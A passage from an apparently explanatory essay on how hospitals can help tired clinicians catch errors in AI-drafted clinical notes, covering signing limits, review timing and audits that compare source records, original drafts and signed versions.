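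This may matter more than the sleep itself. The students in Berlin checked a machine more carefully after a night awake, so rest alone may improve checking less than expected. Waiting also has drawbacks. A doctor who signs her own visit notes the next day will remember less of what the patient said. The day team may find 12 extra summaries waiting at 8 a.m. and rush through them. Colleagues can also mistake an unsigned draft for a checked one, so the record system should label it clearly.

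A hospital could also limit how many drafts one person signs per shift. The limit should depend on how long proper checking takes. If a summary takes 20 minutes to check and the night doctor has one uninterrupted hour for this work, she can sign three. If eight are waiting, the other five have to go to someone else or wait until morning. Without the uninterrupted hour, a limit would leave her with fewer drafts but wouldn't give her time to check them.

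Without a limit, reviewers may approve most of the extra drafts with little scrutiny, as programmers in a study by He and colleagues seem to have done with extra code. But the study doesn't show where a hospital should set the limit.

A colleague on call can help with questions the doctor can't answer from the chart, such as which dose of furosemide the man with heart failure should take at home. Because a junior doctor may hesitate to call, the hospital could list problems that always justify a call, such as an unclear dose of a high-risk medicine. The colleague wouldn't reread the whole draft, so the two would be less likely to rely on each other to check it.

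Finally, a hospital can switch off drafts for tasks where writing is quicker than checking, such as a two-sentence reply to a patient. The doctor then has no draft to follow and no need to decide whether to discard one. Many clinicians already ignore most drafted replies, but nobody seems to have compared errors in the replies they base on drafts with errors in those they write themselves. Writing may also be harder for a tired doctor, so hospitals should probably switch off drafts for short replies but not for discharge summaries.

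### Finding out what reviewers miss

A hospital can't tell whether any of these remedies works unless it knows which errors its reviewers miss. Yesil argues that auditors should compare the original drafts with the signed versions, because edit counts don't show which errors remain. Auditors also need the source record, since a dose can be the same in both versions and still be wrong.

| Source record | Original draft | Signed version | Result |
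|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg | 50 mg | 25 mg | Reviewer corrected the error |
| 25 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | Reviewer missed the error |
| 25 mg | 25 mg | 50 mg | Reviewer added an error |
| Lung nodule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Reviewer missed the omission |
| Lung nodule | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Reviewer removed an important fact |

Comparing only the draft and the signed version would miss the errors in the second and fourth rows, because the reviewer changed nothing.

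The audit is impossible if nobody keeps the original draft. Axon says that Draft One logs when an officer generates a draft and signs it off, "without storing the draft itself". EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that nobody can then tell which parts of a report the AI wrote, or how often officers correct its errors. A hospital that wants to audit its scribe should make sure its contract requires the vendor to keep the drafts, and the recordings or transcripts, long enough for the audit. This means storing sensitive conversations for longer, so it may be best to keep them only for a random sample of visits.

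Auditors shouldn't use a doctor's note in place of the source record. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. These counts depend on how strictly one judges deliberate omissions from a short note. Still, an auditor who treated such notes as correct could blame the AI or the reviewer for errors that neither had made.

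Careful auditing is slow. In the *VeriFact* study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. That is about 2.4 minutes per label, so one auditor would need nearly two and a half hours to check a summary with 60 statements. Checking only the six that could do the most harm would take about 15 minutes.

At that rate, auditing 200 summaries would take about 50 hours. If 5% of them had originally contained a serious error, as in Taylor's pilot, the audit would cover about ten such errors. If the reviewers had caught five, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 24% to 76%. A hospital would need a much larger audit to compare individual doctors, or to show that a new working practice had helped.

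An automated checker could reduce the work by choosing statements for a person to audit. But the auditor should also check a random sample of the statements it didn't flag. Otherwise the audit would miss the same errors as the checker, and the reviewers would seem to catch more errors than they do.

Auditors could also record when the reviewer signed each document and how many others she had signed that shift. Over time, the hospital might learn whether its staff catch fewer errors at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m., though it would have to compare similar documents, because the patients and the work differ at night.

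The audit wouldn't take any of the night doctor's time during her shift, and it could show her errors she would otherwise never hear about. But if she expects punishment for every missed error, she may make harmless edits to look careful, or stop using drafts even when they help. The hospital could publish results only for whole departments and show each doctor her own missed errors in private.
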